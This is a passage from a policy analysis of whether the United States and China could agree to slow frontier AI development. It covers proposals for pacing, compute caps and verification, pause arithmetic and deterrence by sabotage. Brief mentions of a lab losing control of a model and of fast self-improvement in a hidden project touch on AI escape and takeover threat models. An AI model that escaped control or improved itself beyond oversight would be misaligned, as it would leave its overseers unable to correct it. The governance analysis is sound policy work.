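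Both governments accepted the channel, and their written accounts of it match. If either regarded every proposal from the other as a trap, it would probably have refused. The record therefore counts against that kind of ideological explanation, and it suggests that each government can recognise a shared interest in avoiding an accidental conflict despite its view of the other's political system.

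The channel is much weaker evidence about whether the two governments would slow down. It requires little of either government, and it would suit governments that intend to keep racing but want to avoid an accidental war. The Soviet arsenal kept growing for two decades after the 1963 hotline opened. Both governments may think the danger is too small to justify a slower pace, or each may fear that the other would not slow down too. The agreements do not help distinguish these possibilities, because neither side has publicly offered a limit for the other to accept or refuse.

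The first serious use of the channel would be more informative than another summit. If a government promptly reported that one of its own companies had lost control of a model, it would embarrass that company and reveal a weakness to its main rival. Neither government has yet had to harm its own interests in this way for the other's safety.

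## What an agreement to slow development would need

Neither government has offered the other a limit on AI development, so the most detailed proposals come from people who build or study AI in the United States. They disagree about how much extra time safety research needs. The amount matters because the United States might gain some months by itself but would almost certainly need China's help to gain several years.

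### The proposals of 2026

A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,300 people signed it, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). They wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", according to the text printed in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

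The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the employees who signed wanted tools for later use and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. Vague wording is easy to sign, so the signatures are better evidence that these employees fear automated AI research than that they support any particular limit. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast after the breach that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

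Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a more definite proposal in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.
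2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". They would need government support, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder wrote that pacing AI development does not mean halting training. He wanted to tighten export controls and prevent unauthorised distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another.

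On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asked Congress for a law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build the next one, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026). Anthropic already makes its frontier models wait 14 days, and it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But Amodei calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

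The next day Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that this would not be enough. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. If the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

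Amodei and Lifland both distrust the Chinese government. They disagree mainly about alignment, so evidence about Beijing's motives would not settle their dispute. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" of research could greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland does not expect anyone to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence that soon.

A draft agreement that MIRI published in November 2025 is one model for the deal Lifland wants. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computing power used in training, tracks AI chips and checks what they are running. The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. MIRI concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

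### Five forms of restraint

The table assumes that the United States is ahead and China is behind.

| Form | What the United States gives up | What China gives up | What someone must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral American pause | Some or all of its lead | Nothing, though it has fewer new models to copy | Whether the pause is real, if it is meant to persuade China |
| Reciprocal steps | A little speed or secrecy at each step | The same | Each step before the next one |
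| Ban on named uses | A few uses, such as designing biological weapons | The same | What users ask models to do, including in secret laboratories |
| Cap on training compute | Larger training runs, which it is better able to afford | Its plans for larger runs | Where the chips are and what they run |
| Moratorium on superintelligence | The chance to get there first | The chance to overtake | Large training runs and the research behind them |

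A unilateral pause is attractive mainly because it needs no negotiation. But a self-interested China would probably keep developing AI unless it already feared the technology enough to stop by itself. The American Enterprise Institute, quoted by Roussel and colleagues, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Lifland sees a pause partly as a way to show Beijing that Washington is serious. A pause would be evidence of this because a government that planned to win the race would hate to lose the time. But if Beijing regarded every American offer as a trick, it could assume that the work had moved to a secret site.

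Reciprocal steps limit how much either side can lose. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett) describes a version for AI companies. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work, and other developers pause too once they are notified. Two governments could use the same trigger. Reciprocal steps suit self-interested states because cheating on an early step gains them little, and they learn something about the other side from each completed step. The approach is less reliable with a government that expects AGI to decide the whole rivalry, since that government could keep its minor promises and break the one that mattered.

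Governments could agree to ban specific uses of AI whatever their motives. At the UN Security Council, Amodei suggested starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to Roytburg. Even a government set on winning the race gains little from such weapons and has reason to fear terrorists getting them. But the ban would hardly slow AI development, because a model that could help make a weapon could also design a vaccine. It would also be hard to verify, and the Soviet Union cheated on the 1972 biological weapons ban.

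A compute cap would slow development more directly. Companies could not use more than a fixed number of calculations to train a model, though they could keep selling the models they already have. The cap would restrict the United States more at first, since its companies have more chips. If the cap were set above the size of China's largest training runs, China could catch up while obeying it. A self-interested Beijing might therefore like a cap that Trump would reject. A government convinced that AGI is near and decisive would be tempted to cheat, because it might win the race with one secret run above the limit.

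A moratorium on superintelligence would require both sides to give up the most. Roussel and colleagues report that the public statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence could be safe. The two governments would have to agree on who judges that consensus and on which systems come close enough to superintelligence to count. A self-interested state could accept if it thought the danger outweighed the potential gains. An ideological state that fears defeat might also accept, since a moratorium would stop its rival, but it would need much stronger assurance that the rival had stopped.

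### How long the United States could pause alone

As a simplified example, suppose the United States stops improving its models and China continues. The American lead is L months of progress at the speed the United States was advancing before it stopped. China advances at a fraction s of that speed, so it catches up after L/s months.

| American lead (L) | Lasts, if s = 1 | Lasts, if s = 0.5 | s needed for a 12-month pause | s needed for a 24-month pause |
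|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 1 | 0.5 |

AISI measured a range of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead.

How fast China develops AI depends partly on the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. They distil American models, adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, and buy training data after its price has fallen. Spies may also steal secrets. If American companies stop, Chinese companies eventually run out of new things to copy and slow down.

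Figures in ChinaTalk allow a rough estimate of s. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. IFP estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. It also estimates that distillation closes about half of that gap. If the benefit of distillation disappeared on the first day of a pause, China would need about 13 months instead of seven to reach the American level, so s would be about 0.5.

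The benefit would fade more slowly than that, though, because Chinese companies could go on learning from released American models until they had nearly matched them. So s would probably start close to 1 and fall later, and a seven-month lead would last between seven and 13 months. The estimate also depends on how much time an advantage in computing power is worth. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put a tenfold advantage at one to two years, which would make IFP's estimate of 13 months for a sixteenfold advantage cautious.

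A complete American stop might therefore barely provide one year, the lower end of Amodei's "extra year or two", and it would use up the whole lead. Two years would require a longer lead, much slower Chinese progress or Chinese participation. Amodei is not asking for a complete stop, and *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he acknowledges the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. His support for chip controls and curbs on distillation follows from the same arithmetic, because both would lower s.

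Distillation is hard to prevent. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences, which include hiding its models' full reasoning, have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around these defences. A customer using a model for programming also has to see the code it writes and many of the actions it takes, and a rival can train on those.

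The United States could also slow down without stopping. If it continues at a fraction f of its former speed, China catches up after L/(s − f) months, or never if s is no greater than f. With a four-month lead (L = 4), China moving at three-quarters of the former American speed (s = 0.75) and the United States at half (f = 0.5), the lead lasts 16 months. American companies would make eight months' worth of progress in that time, leaving eight extra months for safety research, compared with 5.3 from a complete stop. Slowing down loses this advantage over stopping if s = 1, which is a real possibility because a leader that keeps releasing models gives its rivals more to copy.

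The waiting period Amodei wants Congress to impose would be a slowdown of this kind. Suppose a company needs four months to build each model and can do nothing useful while it waits. A wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch each cycle to six or seven months. With a four-month lead and s = 1, China would catch up in about 9 to 12 months. The real slowdown would be smaller, since people and older models could continue the research during the wait.

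US companies could also keep training new models but release them later. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the US lead, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. The US government has already caused some delays. In 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune.

However, delaying releases does not slow the growth of AI's abilities, and it hides more of that growth from China. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, longer secrecy makes it harder for rivals to sustain a slower pace. Delaying releases, the policy that best protects the American lead, could therefore make an agreement with Beijing harder to reach. In their model, a pause can also be dangerous, because systems already too capable for existing safeguards remain in use.

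For a single company, the lead that matters is over its American competitors, and Freedom Bunker says that lead is rarely more than a few months. Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, shortly before Anthropic announced its delay.

### How each side could check

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter said the world still lacks the tools for a coordinated slowdown. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification technology would let both countries slow down without relying on trust alone, as it did with nuclear weapons. A compute cap would probably need four kinds of check.

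1. **Find the chips.** Inspectors would begin with manufacturers' sales records and each government's list of its data centres. The largest sites are hard to hide, because a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips uses well over 100 megawatts of power and needs visible cooling equipment. Satellite images and electricity records can already reveal such places. They are much less use for small ones. The 750 chips at which Washington's November rule takes effect would need only about one megawatt, which an ordinary commercial building could supply. China also makes its own chips, so Nvidia's records would not account for all of them, and inspectors would need access to Chinese factories.

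2. **Check what the chips run.** Satellites cannot do this, so researchers have proposed that chips keep tamper-resistant records of their work. Inspectors could then rerun a small sample of the calculations to see whether the records were true. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips, because a large training run has to move a great deal of data between them. Washington and Beijing have not tried any of this on each other. It would also be difficult to decide what counts as training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the good ones, so much of the work resembles ordinary customer use.

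3. **Inspect the sites.** People would need to visit declared data centres, count the chips and look for equipment that bypassed the records. They would also need the right to visit undeclared buildings at short notice, or a cheat could simply leave a site off the list. Embedded evaluators are the closest thing in use today. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them. But they are there by a company's invitation, and Beijing would have little reason to believe American evaluators about an American company. A joint or neutral team would be more convincing, though each government would worry that it might steal models or military secrets.

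4. **Protect people who report cheating.** A large secret project would need many engineers, and any of them might talk. An agreement could give them a confidential way to reach inspectors and forbid retaliation. It would probably work better in the United States than in China, where a researcher who told foreigners about a state project could face prosecution. Inspectors could ask to interview staff abroad, but Chinese authorities already restrict some AI researchers' travel.

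IFP recommends starting work on verification now, with Washington using its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare the measures and national AI institutes building the technical capacity for them. Its policy list, published in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, includes verification for "mutually distrustful parties" but also measures to extend the American lead over China. An American planner can pursue both aims, but Chinese officials would notice the effort to extend the lead.

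Secret sites are the most obvious way to evade an agreement. If China hid a tenth of its chips and IFP's 16-to-one estimate is right, the secret project would have about 1/160 of the computing power of the top American companies. That would be far too little to win an open race quickly, but the project could keep advancing while everyone else paused.

More efficient training would make such a project more dangerous every year. Epoch AI has estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. At that rate, a run that needs 90,000 chips today would need about 10,000 in two years. A fixed cap would therefore allow more capable models over time, and small hidden sites would become more useful. The two governments could lower the cap every year, but eventually it would affect ordinary businesses and universities. They could also restrict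 research into efficiency, as the MIRI draft would, but inspectors could not check compliance by counting, as they can with chips.

Verification looks most promising for a slowdown that lasts a few years and starts while frontier models still need huge data centres. It offers much less protection for an agreement meant to last decades.

### Three objections

The usual American objection is that China would cheat, as the Soviet Union did on biological weapons. The best reply is that monitoring only has to detect a large violation before it becomes decisive. The United States would start with a lead and far more chips, and it could resume its own work if it found a secret site. This reply is convincing for a compute cap with good inspections, but not for a ban on particular uses that nobody can observe. It also fails if the AI in a small secret project could improve itself too fast for the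 United States to respond. Beijing would want the same protection against American cheating.

The main Chinese objection is that a freeze would preserve American primacy. In September, Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). China rejected the 1963 nuclear test ban for a similar reason. The objection is fair if a freeze holds each country at its current level while export controls continue.

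It is weaker against a common ceiling, because the follower could keep developing until it caught up with the leader. The United States could also share some of the benefits. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) suggests giving other countries access to frontier models that stay on secure hardware, to reduce their fear of being left behind. But China would then depend on a service that Washington could switch off, so it would probably want chips as well. Each of these concessions makes it harder to win support for the deal in the United States, where Trump has promised to keep the lead.

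An American president cannot bind his successors, and Trump leaves office in January 2029. An agreement signed in early 2027 could run for almost two years under him, about as long as Amodei says he needs. The change of president is a much more serious problem for Lifland, who wants many years. Congress could make the limits harder to reverse by writing them into law, but China would still need to protect itself against an American withdrawal.

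An agreement can survive a change of president if it remains worth keeping, but it should leave neither side helpless if it ends. For example, it could require either government to give six months' notice before leaving, with inspections continuing until then, so that the other has time to restart its own work. This would protect Washington as well as Beijing, because Xi can change Chinese policy without waiting for an election.

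### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang offer an alternative that needs no agreement. They argue that a state will sabotage a rival's AI project if it thinks the project is about to give the rival control over everyone else. Attacks could escalate from covert interference in a training run to bombing data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If each side expects the other to sabotage its project, neither has much reason to rush.

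Threatening to destroy data centres has some advantages over a treaty. Neither side has to trust the other's promises, and a new president inherits the ability to carry out the threat. The threat may also work against an ideological government that no argument would persuade, because it could not train a model in a destroyed data centre.

But a government would still have to know when to attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that estimates of what it can do are often wrong. AI also improves gradually, so there may be no obvious moment when a project becomes intolerable. A state that expected sabotage could spread its chips among many sites or put them underground, which would also make later inspections harder.

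The threat of sabotage also has to be believable. In the earlier worked example for the formal models, a state that holds back while its rival races expects −14.5 when the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent. Suppose sabotage works half the time, returning both states to 0 when it does, and any attack might start a war as bad as the catastrophe, at −100. If the chance of war is 5 percent, attacking has an expected payoff of 0.5 × (−14.5) − 5, or −12.25, which is better than doing nothing. If the chance is 10 percent, the payoff falls to −17.25, and a rival that knows this can ignore the threat. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a small change in the risk of war can determine whether the threat is believable.

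The weaker side might also choose a different target. Werner warned that if China became convinced it could not catch up, it might try to disrupt advanced chip production, or even move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of these chips. That could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

*Against racing to AGI* treats carefully designed deterrence as a possible addition to cooperation, but lists preventive war among the main dangers of a race. Deterrence and cooperation could support each other. An agreement would define which projects were forbidden, and inspectors could show that a suspicious data centre was harmless before anyone attacked it. The possibility of sabotage would give governments a reason not to cheat.
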